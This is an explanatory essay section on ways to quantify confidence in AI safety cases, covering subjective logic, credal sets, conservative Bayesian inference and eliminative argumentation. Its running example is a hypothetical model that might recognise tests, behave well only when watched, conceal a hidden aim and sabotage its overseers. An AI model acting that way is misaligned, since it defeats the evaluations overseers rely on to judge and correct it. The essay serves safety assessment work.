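*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* extends this approach to systems already in operation. Its example is a driver-assistance component that detects traffic cones at construction sites. In testing, the component found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives the opinion (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008). The last number, the uncertainty, is close to zero, so the researchers raise it by hand because they don't know how good the test dataset was.

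In a driving simulation, a monitor checks the component in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the component misses at least half of the nearby cones. A window with no violations produces the opinion (0.83, 0, 0.17), which cumulative fusion combines with the existing opinion about the component.

Fusion alone responds weakly to violations. Suppose the existing opinion is (0.8, 0, 0.2), and a window has eight clean frames and two violations. Adding the counts gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so belief doesn't fall. The researchers add a penalty that moves part of the belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. If the fraction moved equals the window's own disbelief, one sixth, the result is (0.67, 0.23, 0.10). In their simulation, belief drops when violations occur and then recovers slowly.

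The method puts a quick response to danger ahead of statistical accuracy, so it deliberately does not use a Bayesian update. As a result, the opinion (0.67, 0.23, 0.10) corresponds to about 13 favourable and 5 unfavourable observations, although the actual totals are 16 and 2. An operator can use this opinion to trigger an alarm but shouldn't treat it as an estimate of the failure rate.

The slow recovery also suits a cone detector better than a model that might be a saboteur, because a detector that misses cones in one scene may work well in the next. But if a monitor catches a model sabotaging its overseers, a thousand clean windows afterwards shouldn't restore much confidence, since the model might only have become more careful.

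### From a pass rate to a safety claim

Suppose a model passes all 200 tests in a suite. With *W* = 2, belief is 200/202, or 0.99, and uncertainty is 0.01. The formula counts test results, so this opinion is about how the model does on tests of this kind. Copying the 0.99 into a safety case as belief that the model is safe would be a mistake, because it would treat each passed test as an observation that the safety claim is true.

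Even as a statement about tests, 0.99 does not mean that the model will probably pass a long series of them. Under the matching distribution, Beta(201, 1), the chance that the model passes all of the next *n* tests is 201/(201 + *n*). That is 99.5% for one more test but only 17% for another 1,000. A claim that a model will not sabotage anything in deployment covers far more than 1,000 tasks.

Deployment also differs from testing. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) found that a vision system detected people in driving images at a rate of 65.3% over all 24,650 cases, with an uncertainty of about 0.0001. In fog at dawn or dusk, the system detected only 5 of 22 people, and the opinion for those conditions had a projected probability of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.083. The pooled figure was very precise, but it described a mixture of conditions in which fog was rare.

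Their remedy is to keep a separate opinion for each situation. For a model that can recognise tests, this means one opinion for when it suspects a test and another for when it doesn't. If it suspected a test all 200 times, the opinion for when it doesn't stays at (0, 0, 1), however many more suspected tests it passes.

In subjective logic, a conditional opinion has to connect the test results to the claim. Suppose an assessor thinks that reliably passing such tests would justify only (0.6, 0, 0.4) about the model's safety, because a saboteur might recognise them. Deduction then turns the 0.99 into a belief of just under 0.6, and even 2,000 passes out of 2,000 would leave it just under 0.6. The conditional opinion sets this limit, so the assessor needs evidence for that opinion. Developers could deliberately build saboteurs and see how many pass the same tests, or check how often the model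 can tell test tasks from real ones.

The strengths in the invented example already include a judgement of this kind, since they are about the safety claim itself. If Suite A had consisted of 200 passes, an assessor whose belief in its reliability as a guide to deployment was 0.81 would have discounted a belief of 0.99 to 0.80. No one can observe a model's safety eight times, so the "eight observations" in the table are not literal, which weakens the argument for adding counts.

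Jøsang distinguishes repeatable events from single facts. In a 2016 tutorial, also called *Subjective Logic*, he contrasts a coin toss with the statement that Oswald killed Kennedy. Someone might give both a probability of one half but be confident in that figure only for the coin. Jøsang argues that it makes no sense to hold belief and disbelief at the same time about an event that can happen only once. He says the assessor should cancel them against each other and move the cancelled amounts to uncertainty, keeping the projected probability the same.

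Whether a particular model will sabotage its overseers is a single fact of this sort. Jøsang's correction changes the fused result for all three sources from (0.72, 0.17, 0.11) to (0.55, 0, 0.45). It leaves the projected probability at 0.77 but makes the uncertainty four times as large.

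## Imprecise probabilities

The Bayesian network and subjective logic both gave 0.77 for the safety claim, starting from an assumed probability of 0.5. Nothing in the example supports 0.5 better than 0.3 or 0.8. Defenders of imprecise probabilities think that an assessor in this position should work with every probability that the evidence does not rule out, instead of picking one.

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed the best-known versions of this view. Levi argued that people can decline to give an exact probability without being unclear about their own beliefs. They may have reached "a very clear and cool judgement" that any exact number would be arbitrary (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Philosophers often attribute to the statistician I. J. Good a different view, that people have exact probabilities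 but can't observe them well. On that view, an assessor could narrow the range by thinking harder, whereas on Levi's view only more evidence would justify narrowing it.

A betting problem from the economist Daniel Ellsberg gives imprecise probabilities some support. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Both choices make sense as a preference for known odds if the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Critics reply that people may just suspect the bet is rigged.

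### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, all of which the evidence leaves open. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The two are linked, since

upper probability of *X* = 1 − lower probability of not-*X*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold exact probabilities. When new evidence comes in, every member updates by Bayes' rule, and their updated probabilities form the new set.

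Walley interpreted the two limits as prices, as did Troffaes (2018) in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the model is safe. The lower probability is the highest price the assessor would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the assessor would sell it. An ordinary Bayesian would buy and sell at the same price. With an interval from 0.33 to 0.98, the assessor would buy below 33 cents, sell above 98 cents, and do neither in between.

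### The three sources together

Suppose the assessor will say only that the prior probability of safety is between 0.2 and 0.9, and doesn't know how far Suites A and B depend on each other. If the suites are independent, an unsafe model passes both with probability 0.06. If Suite B adds nothing to Suite A, this probability is 0.2. It can't be higher, because an unsafe model passes Suite A with probability 0.2. Audit C keeps its likelihood ratio of 0.4.

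The lowest probability of safety combines the lowest prior with the most dependence. A prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.25, so

0.25 × (1/0.2) × 0.4 = 0.5,

which is a probability of 0.33. The highest combines a prior of 0.9, or odds of 9, with independence:

9 × (1/0.06) × 0.4 = 60,

which is a probability of 0.98.

| What the assessor leaves open | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| Only the dependence between the suites (prior 0.5) | 0.67 to 0.87 |
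| Only the prior (dependence as in the network with the hidden cause) | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| Both | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| Both, and a false alarm rate for Audit C between 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.20 to 0.99 |

Most of the interval's width comes from the prior, whose highest odds are 36 times its lowest. The dependence between the suites changes the odds by a factor of only 3.3. Learning how often models of this kind are saboteurs would therefore narrow the interval more than learning how much the suites overlap, although the overlap is probably easier to investigate.

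A new, independent result with a likelihood ratio of exactly 10 multiplies both the lowest and highest odds by 10. The probability interval narrows considerably, to between 0.83 and 0.998, but the highest odds are still 120 times the lowest. If the prior had ranged from 0 to 1, no amount of such evidence would have narrowed the interval.

### How belief functions fit in

Every belief function in Dempster–Shafer theory gives the lower probabilities of some credal set. Suite A's belief of 0.8 and plausibility of 1, for example, match the set of all probabilities of safety from 0.8 to 1. Shafer rejected this interpretation, and the two theories give different results when an assessor combines evidence.

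Using Bayes' rule to update every member of that credal set on the alarm from Audit C gives an interval from 0.62 to 1. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.62 and a plausibility of only 0.77. The upper ends differ because the set has a member that already assigns probability 1 to the model being safe, and Bayes' rule can never change that probability.

Dempster's rule gives the narrower answer here, but its narrowness can come from assumptions that nobody has made. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show this with an old puzzle about three prisoners, one of whom, chosen at random, will receive parole. The first prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names the second. Let *d* be the unknown chance that the guard would name the second prisoner if the first were getting parole. By Bayes' rule,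 the first prisoner's chance of parole is now

*d* / (1 + *d*),

which lies between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, as though *d* were 1. It would also give 1/2 if the guard named the third prisoner, as though the guard were certain to name that one instead. The guard can't be certain to do both.

Someone who bets on these figures can lose money whatever happens. Before asking, the prisoner would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he is refused parole, which he values at 67 cents. After hearing either name, he would pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he gets parole, which he now values at 50 cents. He has then spent $1.05 on two tickets, only one of which will pay $1.

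### Two hundred passes in 200 tests

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model applies credal sets to counts. For tests with two outcomes, it starts from every Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution whose total *a* + *b* equals a chosen number *s*. (With more outcomes, it uses Dirichlet distributions, which generalise the Beta.) After *n* tests with *k* failures, the probability of a failure on the next test lies between

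*k* / (*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*).

Before any tests, the interval for the probability of failure is 0 to 1. After 200 passes in 200 tests, with *s* = 2, it is 0 to 2/202, or about 0.0099. Subjective logic gave an uncertainty of the same size for this record because its constant *W* has the same role as *s*.

*Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) points out that an ordinary uniform prior depends on how one groups the outcomes. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this weakness.

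The same paper presents Walley's set of priors as a way around the problem. If the outcomes are "pass" and "fail", 200 passes give an estimated failure probability of 1/202, or 0.005. If failures are split into open and covert sabotage, the same record gives 2/203, about twice as much. Walley's set gives a range of 0 to 0.0099 in both cases.

The upper limit still depends on *s*, the number of tests at which the data count as much as the prior. Changing *s* from 1 to 10 raises the limit from 0.005 to 0.048. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) found values from 1 to 10 reasonable for its own problem, estimating how often backup components fail together. The paper also shows that using a single prior can hide how much an estimate depends on that prior. None of the 36 recorded failures took out all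 four components at once, and the estimated share that would was 0.001 under one standard prior and 0.025 under another.

The model can learn from a starting interval of 0 to 1 because its ignorance is only partial. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) notes that the model restricts the probabilities of some combinations of outcomes before any tests are run. With *s* = 2, the chance that the first test fails and the second passes is at most 1/6, whereas an assessor who allowed any failure rate would have to allow a chance as high as 1/4.

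For a clean run through the next 1,000 tests, to which subjective logic gave a 17% chance, the interval is 0.03 to 1.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer may be unwilling to say even that a Beta distribution describes its beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that the assessor is prepared to defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements is least favorable to the claim. The airliner calculation near the start used this method to find that 95% prior confidence made failure-free testing ten times as valuable.

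*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from an assessor's prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε. For example, an assessor might be 80% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, so θ = 0.8 and ε = 1/10,000. The claim to be assessed is that the failure rate is at most *p*, where *p* is larger than ε. A system with failure rate *x* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ.

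The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the allowed rate at which a clean record is least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence in the claim:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.8 and ε = 1 in 10,000, 200 passes support 0.97 confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100. The same 200 passes raise confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 only from 0.80 to 0.83, and reaching 0.95 would take 1,731 passes. No number of passes can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has not said how likely such low rates are.

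An assessor's prior confidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, or increase it. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a standard statistical analysis requires 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident of that needs 476 million.

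They also consider a car that someone has tested in one city and wants to use in another, which resembles the step from testing an AI model to deploying it. Suppose the assessor above is 90% confident that the model's failure rate in deployment is no higher than in tests. The worst prior gives the other 10% to a model that practically never fails a test but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 deployed tasks. Using their formula with these figures, the lowest confidence that the deployed failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 changes as follows:

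| Passes in a row, with no evidence from deployment | Lowest confidence in the deployment claim |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 0.83 |
| 20,000 | 0.49 |

A model that fails one test in 10,000 has only a 14% chance of passing 20,000 in a row, while a model that behaves perfectly whenever someone tests it would pass them all. Past a certain point, a longer clean record therefore favours the second kind of model. The resulting fall in confidence comes from assuming the worst case, and an assessor who could also defend some confidence in a failure rate near zero would see a smaller fall. It is still a good reason to collect evidence from deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aircraft makers can do this in stages, since assurance on the first day needs to cover only the first few aircraft and the first few months.

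Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, because each claim has its own worst prior. A prior that is pessimistic about whether the failure rate is below some limit may be optimistic about the average failure rate, so assessors can't use the same prior for both. Salako and Muhammad also warn that small departures from independence between tests can change the results significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method to tests that may not be independent.

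### Deciding with an interval

Suppose that a full release gains 10 units if the model is safe and costs 90 if it is unsafe, so that it pays only when the probability of safety is above 0.9. A limited release gains 4 or costs 40. With the interval from 0.33 to 0.98, the expected values are:

| Option | If safe | If unsafe | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −90 | −57 | +8 |
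| Limited release | +4 | −40 | −25 | +3 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Troffaes compares several rules for choices like this. The worst-case rule, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Under this rule, the developer holds the model back. Conservative Bayesian inference amounts to using the same rule to accept or reject a system.

E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, permits any option that is best under at least one member of the credal set. Full release is best for probabilities above 0.9 and holding back is best for those below, so the developer may do either. The limited release is ruled out because it is never best.

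Walley's maximality rule rejects an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability in the set. The limited release beats a full release when the probability of safety is below 0.89, and beats holding back when it is above 0.91. Neither alternative beats the limited release across the whole set, so all three options remain. If better safeguards reduced the loss from a failed limited release from 40 to 20, it would be the best choice when the probability of safety is between 0.83 and 0.92, so E-admissibility would also allow it.

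A still more permissive rule, interval dominance, rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses this rule with language models. It attaches several small sets of extra trained weights to one fixed model and treats their differing answers as a credal set. The system commits to an answer only when no other answer could be more probable under any distribution in the set. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) also applies credal sets to language models, to expose gaps in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Both papers concern uncertainty in a model's output, but an evaluator could use the same commitment rule for a safety verdict. In the example, the rule would produce no verdict, because the range for "safe" (0.33 to 0.98)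 overlaps the range for "unsafe" (0.02 to 0.67).

The worst-case rule always gives an answer in a decision about sabotage, but that answer depends only on the bottom of the interval. The developer would therefore act the same way on 0.33 to 0.98 as on 0.33 to 0.34, even though the first interval is a reason to keep investigating and the second is a reason to change the model.

### When evidence widens the interval

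New evidence can widen a probability interval no matter what the evidence is, an effect called dilation. For example, the first prisoner's chance of parole was exactly 1/3 before he asked and somewhere between 0 and 1/2 after either answer.

Suppose an assessor can put the probability of safety at exactly 0.95, and then finds an old report on a perfectly accurate test. The report gives the result as a 1 or a 0, but nobody remembers which meant "safe", and the assessor has no view. If the report shows a 1, the probability of safety rises in members of the credal set that give a high probability to 1 meaning "safe", and falls in those that give it a low probability. The interval widens from the single value 0.95 to the full range from 0 to 1, and it would widen just as much if the report showed a 0.

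The philosopher Roger White objects that anyone who knows their interval will be 0 to 1 tomorrow, whatever they learn, should adopt that interval today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the initial beliefs were never entirely precise. In this case, the probability that the model is safe *and* the report shows a 1 was already anywhere from 0 to 0.95. The sets of distributions after a 1 and after a 0 also differ, even though they give the same interval for safety.

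That reply is fairly convincing about belief, and the wide interval is useful because it shows that everything now depends on what the code meant. The reply is less convincing about decisions. Before opening the report, the developer expects a full release to be worth 5 units. After opening it, the worst-case rule requires holding the model back, whichever number is inside. The developer would therefore do better not to open the report, which is a bad incentive in a safety process.

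Assessors can sometimes rule dilation out. According to *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013), it can occur only if the set includes a distribution under which the new evidence is irrelevant. If the assessor could say that a result of 1 meant "safe" with a probability of at least 0.6, a 1 would move the interval to between 0.97 and 1, and a 0 would move it to between 0 and 0.93. So before relying on a new kind of audit, it is worth establishing at least which results are evidence of safety and which are evidence against it.

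### Indecision and arbitrary limits

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that imprecise probabilities lead to bad choices even without new evidence. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees $5. But each bet has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so if you judge them one at a time by the worst case, you will refuse both.

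Some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged, and a person who compares whole plans will see that accepting both guarantees $5 while refusing both gives them nothing. Defenders add that a theory of belief shouldn't rank two options when the evidence doesn't. But a developer still has to either release or hold back, and if the rule permits both, commercial pressure may well determine the choice unless the developer has agreed beforehand on what to do in that case.

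The remaining objection is that if 0.5 was arbitrary, so are the interval's endpoints, 0.2 and 0.9. Lowering the 0.2 to 0.1 would lower the bottom of the final interval from 0.33 to 0.18. An assessor who used a set of possible intervals instead would have to justify the limits of that set too. The usual answer, a practical one, is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as the problem requires, and that a single number is too simple for this problem.

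An assessor can also run the calculation backwards. For the lowest probability of safety to reach 0.9, the prior must be at least 0.82 if Suite B adds nothing, or 0.57 if the suites are independent. Reviewers can then debate whether a prior below 0.82 is reasonable without agreeing on how far below it might be.

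## Baconian confidence and the elimination of doubts

In the worst-case calculation for a model that might behave well only in tests, 20,000 consecutive passes supported less confidence about deployment than 3,000 did. Defenders of Baconian confidence would not have expected the extra passes to help. In their view, a favourable result adds to confidence only if it removes a specific reason for doubting the claim, and repeating a test can't remove a doubt that the test doesn't address.

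Safety engineers took up this approach partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) give the example of the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Having plenty of favourable evidence seems to have discouraged them from looking for hazards they had missed.

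### Cohen's ordered tests

*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the idea to a scientific method that Francis Bacon published in 1620. Someone studying heat, for example, would list cases where heat occurs, similar cases where it doesn't, and cases where it varies. They would then reject any proposed cause that didn't match all three lists. Bacon thought support for a general rule grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it holds, but he never explained how to grade that support.

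In the 1970s, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that confidence in a hypothesis should grow as reasons for doubting it are eliminated. One of his examples is Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees came back to it. They might have been following the cardboard's shape or smell, so he varied those too. Watching more bees under the original conditions would not have ruled out either explanation.

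In Cohen's system, each field has a list of variables that have proved able to falsify hypotheses of a certain kind, with the strongest falsifiers first. Each test varies the next variable on the list along with all the earlier ones, so a hypothesis that passes the third test has also passed the first two. If the last test it passes is number *i* of *n*, its grade is *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*". Repeating a test can't raise the grade, but it can lower it by exposing an earlier mistake.

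Cohen applied this to statistics as well. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the grade rises only if the estimate holds up when relevant circumstances change. Running 2,000 tests on an AI model would give a more precise estimate of its pass rate than running 200, but the grade would stay the same if all the tests came from the same scenario generator.

The grade is only a rank. On a single list, 4|6 is better than 3|6, but nobody can say by how much, and the step from 3 to 4 may be worth more or less than the step from 1 to 2. Cohen considered simply counting the tests passed but rejected the idea because some variables are much better than others at exposing a false hypothesis. For instance, whether a bird is mating probably matters more to a claim about its plumage than the temperature does. Grades from different lists can be compared only at zero and at the maximum.

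David Schum, who studied evidence in law and other fields, extended the system to chains of inference. Suppose a witness reports an event. A listener has to infer that the witness believes the report, that the belief matches what the witness's senses registered, and that those senses were accurate. Each step has its own list of questions. If the witness does well on the first 4 of 6 questions about honesty, 3 of 5 about objectivity and 4 of 4 about eyesight, two questions are open after the first step and four by the end. Longer chains therefore tend to leave more questions unanswered.

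Schum added up open questions in this way, but also insisted that the grades are only ranks, so adding them is meaningless. Graydon suggests a reading that removes the conflict, in which the listener keeps the three grades separate. One witness's report is then at least as well supported as another's if it does at least as well on every list. A witness with grades of 5, 2 and 4 would be neither better nor worse than the one above, who has 4, 3 and 4.

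### Three ways to attack an argument

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) turned Cohen's idea into a method for engineers, which they later named eliminative argumentation. They call a reason for doubt a defeater and distinguish three kinds. Their example is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example | What follows if it is true |
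|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | The claim is false |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The evidence is wrong, but he may still be British |
| Undercutting | The inference | His parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda | Birth there did not make him British, but he may have become British later |

They then apply the method to a small program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error serious enough to make every run through it fail. One successful test runs three of the four blocks, which removes three of the four rebutting defeaters. The only undercutting defeater is that the inference might be invalid, and a short proof removes it. Three undermining defeaters remain: the judgement that the test succeeded could be wrong, the results could belong to another version of the program,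 and the record of which blocks ran could be mistaken. In total, four of the eight defeaters have been removed, so the Baconian confidence is 4|8.

The probability of the claim, by contrast, may change very little. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an error, testing raises the probability that the program is free of them from 0.996 to 0.999. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count because it shows what the test achieved. That's a fair point, but someone deciding whether to run the program would surely want to know the 0.999. Goodenough and colleagues would put any probability that matters into the claim itself, such as "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then list the doubts about that claim.

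Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argue in *Eliminative Induction* that a successful test means nothing until somebody states which doubt it removes. They list six doubts about whether the markings on a medical device's keypad are clear, and remove four. The remaining two are that the people who tried the keypad were not typical, and that the test conditions were not typical. They care much more about these two than about the total number of doubts.

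### Six doubts about the model

Suppose assessors list six doubts about the claim that the model in the invented example will not sabotage its overseers, and rank the doubts by how likely each is to overturn the claim.

| Rank | Doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test recognition: the model recognises tests and behaves well because of it | Undercutting | Stands |
| 2 | Grader error: the grading model misses unsafe acts | Undermining | Removed |
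| 3 | Unrealistic scenarios: the tests are unlike deployment | Undercutting | Stands |
| 4 | Hidden aim: the signal in Audit C reflects an aim that the model conceals | Rebutting | Stands |
| 5 | Version change: the deployed model differs from the tested one | Undermining | Removed |
| 6 | Rare acts: unsafe acts are too rare for the sample to catch | Undercutting | Removed |

The assessors remove the doubt about grader error by planting unsafe acts in test transcripts and confirming that the grader flags them. They remove the doubt about version change by checking that the two models are identical. If the model passes all 4,603 tests in Suite A, they can also remove the doubt about rare acts, provided that a failure rate below one in 1,000 is good enough. A model that fails one test in 1,000 would pass them all only about 1% of the time, since 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01. Once the doubt is gone, further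 passes add no confidence. Goodenough and colleagues likewise say that if 15,000 successful tests remove a doubt, running 30,000 would not increase confidence.

Counting the doubts removed gives 3|6, but Cohen's grade is 0|6 because test recognition, the first doubt on the list, has not been removed. The grade means only that the model's good behaviour has not yet been tested successfully against the most important doubt, not that the model is unsafe. Removing any other doubt would raise the count, but Cohen's grade will stay at 0|6 until test recognition is ruled out.

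| Doubts removed | Count | Cohen's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grader error, version change, rare acts | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The same three and unrealistic scenarios | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| The same three and test recognition | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| All except hidden aim | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Making the scenarios more realistic and stopping the model from recognising tests each raise the count by one, but only stopping recognition raises Cohen's grade. If the assessors had ranked the three removed doubts at the top, the grade would have been 3|6 from the start, so somebody has to justify the ranking.

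Cohen's cumulative tests would also be harder to pass than this table suggests. The assessors would have to check the grader in situations that the model doesn't recognize as tests, because a grader that catches planted acts might still miss the subtler ones a model commits in those situations.

Suite B adds nothing to either figure, because it shares Suite A's generator and grader, and A was already large enough to remove the doubt about rare acts. In the Bayesian network with the hidden cause, a pass on B still had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, so it raised the probability of safety a little. In the Baconian approach, a pass on B has no effect unless somebody can name a doubt that it removes. If A had been too small, B's extra tests might have removed the doubt about rare acts.

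Dempster's rule gave a belief of 0.86 in safety despite Audit C's alarm, because the two suites outweighed it. In eliminative argumentation, the alarm blocks acceptance, because no number of passed tests can outweigh an unresolved rebuttal. Someone has to find out what the signal means, perhaps by looking for it in models nobody suspects.

Developers who can't remove a doubt can change the system or narrow their claim about it. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that sometimes fails in the cold. Its makers can fix it, or they can claim only that it works above freezing. An AI developer could retrain the model, or claim only that it is safe for tasks closely resembling the tests. The narrower claim would remove the doubt about unrealistic scenarios, but it would also rule out many of the uses the developer had in mind.

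### Graydon's objection to counting

Graydon accepts listing and removing doubts but objects to doing arithmetic on the counts, because doubts differ too much in importance. For example, one might doubt a software test report because the engineers may have tested the wrong version, or because random memory errors may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. The first is a serious possibility and the second is close to absurd, yet removing either one gives a confidence of 1|2.

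Goodenough and colleagues knew that doubts differ in importance. They replied that developers would not pad a list with trivial doubts, just as they would not pad a safety case with trivial hazards. Graydon points out that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. In the four-block program, the successful test removes three of four rebutting doubts if the analyst counts blocks, but one of two if the analyst counts possible paths through the program, leaving one doubt in both cases.

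The problem gets worse when people use the counts in further calculations. Duan and colleagues proposed turning them into a Beta distribution, with the number of removed doubts as *a* and the number remaining as *b*. The six doubts about the model would give Beta(3, 3), which has a mean of 0.5. An assessor could instead split grader error into five doubts, one for each type of unsafe act, and remove them all with the same check. The count would then become 7|10 and the mean would rise to 0.7, even though the assessor has no new evidence.

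Cohen's fixed order prevents some of these mistakes, because a higher grade on the same list always means the claim has survived more. But it allows comparisons only between claims that face the same list, so a developer couldn't use it to set one pass mark for every safety case. Graydon accepts that a simple count might still be useful if most doubts are about equally important, but he found no study that had tested this. He recommends giving the count a new name and telling readers that nobody has shown it to be valid.

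Diemert and colleagues, including two of the inventors of eliminative argumentation, later developed a version with less arithmetic. They grade confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and write down which combinations of evidence justify each grade. For a sorting routine, code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence that it has no defects, and adding a formal proof raises this to high. They say doubts are "resolved" instead of eliminated, because some doubt almost always remains in real systems. The grades are still judgements, but readers can see and dispute the rule behind each one.

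### Checking the argument before calculating

Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for safety cases, also depends on finding and resolving defeaters, but assessors do not count them. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out the order of assessment:

1. Check that the argument is complete, so that every claim rests on other claims, evidence, stated assumptions or openly accepted risks.
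2. Judge whether the written justification for each step is good enough.
3. Ask whether any credible new information could change those judgements.
4. Only then calculate a probability, mainly to see which parts of the case need more work.

They give each claim one of three labels: true, false or unsupported. An open doubt makes the claim it affects unsupported, even if nobody has investigated the doubt yet, and the unsupported label passes up the argument to the top claim. A false premise also makes a conclusion unsupported rather than false. In the data-leak example, a weak red team didn't show that the agent would leak data.

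If an investigation confirms a doubt, the developers change the argument or the system. If it refutes the doubt, they can keep a record for later reviewers who might have the same worry. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. Someone doubts that these checks are enough. Investigation shows that all three parts could work today and fail next week, so the argument must also address how long they will last.

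This scheme still uses likelihood ratios to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The claim counts as true if the evidence strongly favours it, unsupported if the evidence is weak, and false if the evidence is strongly against it. The alarm from Audit C had a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so the claim that the model has no hidden aim would be unsupported at best.

Three doubts about the model are still open, so the claim that it will not sabotage its overseers is unsupported. It would be just as unsupported if only one were open. Assessors who insisted on eliminating every doubt before calculating a probability would never reach the calculation.

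*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also includes no assessment of confidence in the top claim, because the case still had open defeaters. The reviewers did rate the strength of the evidence in words, finding moderate support for the claim that the model lacks the stealth of the best humans on the tasks tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment.

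### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose a similar scheme. Most of them work at DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses the safety of industrial systems. They mark a basic claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires four things:

- the evidence is ample and points consistently one way, and somebody has actively looked for evidence against the claim;
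- its interpretation is uncontroversial;
- it comes from a trusted source with no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it;
- the methods behind it are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless the developer can treat it as a controlled assumption. The developer can do this if somebody can reliably enforce the claim, or detect when it stops being true and respond. For example, a developer could treat "the deployed version is the tested one" as an assumption if software checks the version every time the model starts.

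A conclusion takes the value of the claims beneath it if the justification for inferring it from them is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, whatever the value of those claims. Hafver and colleagues apply this rule to software that looks for cracks in photographs of structures. Good evidence shows that the software finds as many cracks in a set of photographs as human experts do. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, so it remains uncertain whether the software is as good as a physical inspection.

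The doubt about unrealistic scenarios is similar. Suite A can give strong knowledge of how the model behaves in tests, but the safety claim stays uncertain until somebody justifies the inference from tests to deployment.

This rule could easily produce probabilities. Treating complete ignorance as 0.5, the probability of a conclusion would be

P(conclusion) = P(lower claims) × P(justification) + 0.5 × (1 − P(justification)).

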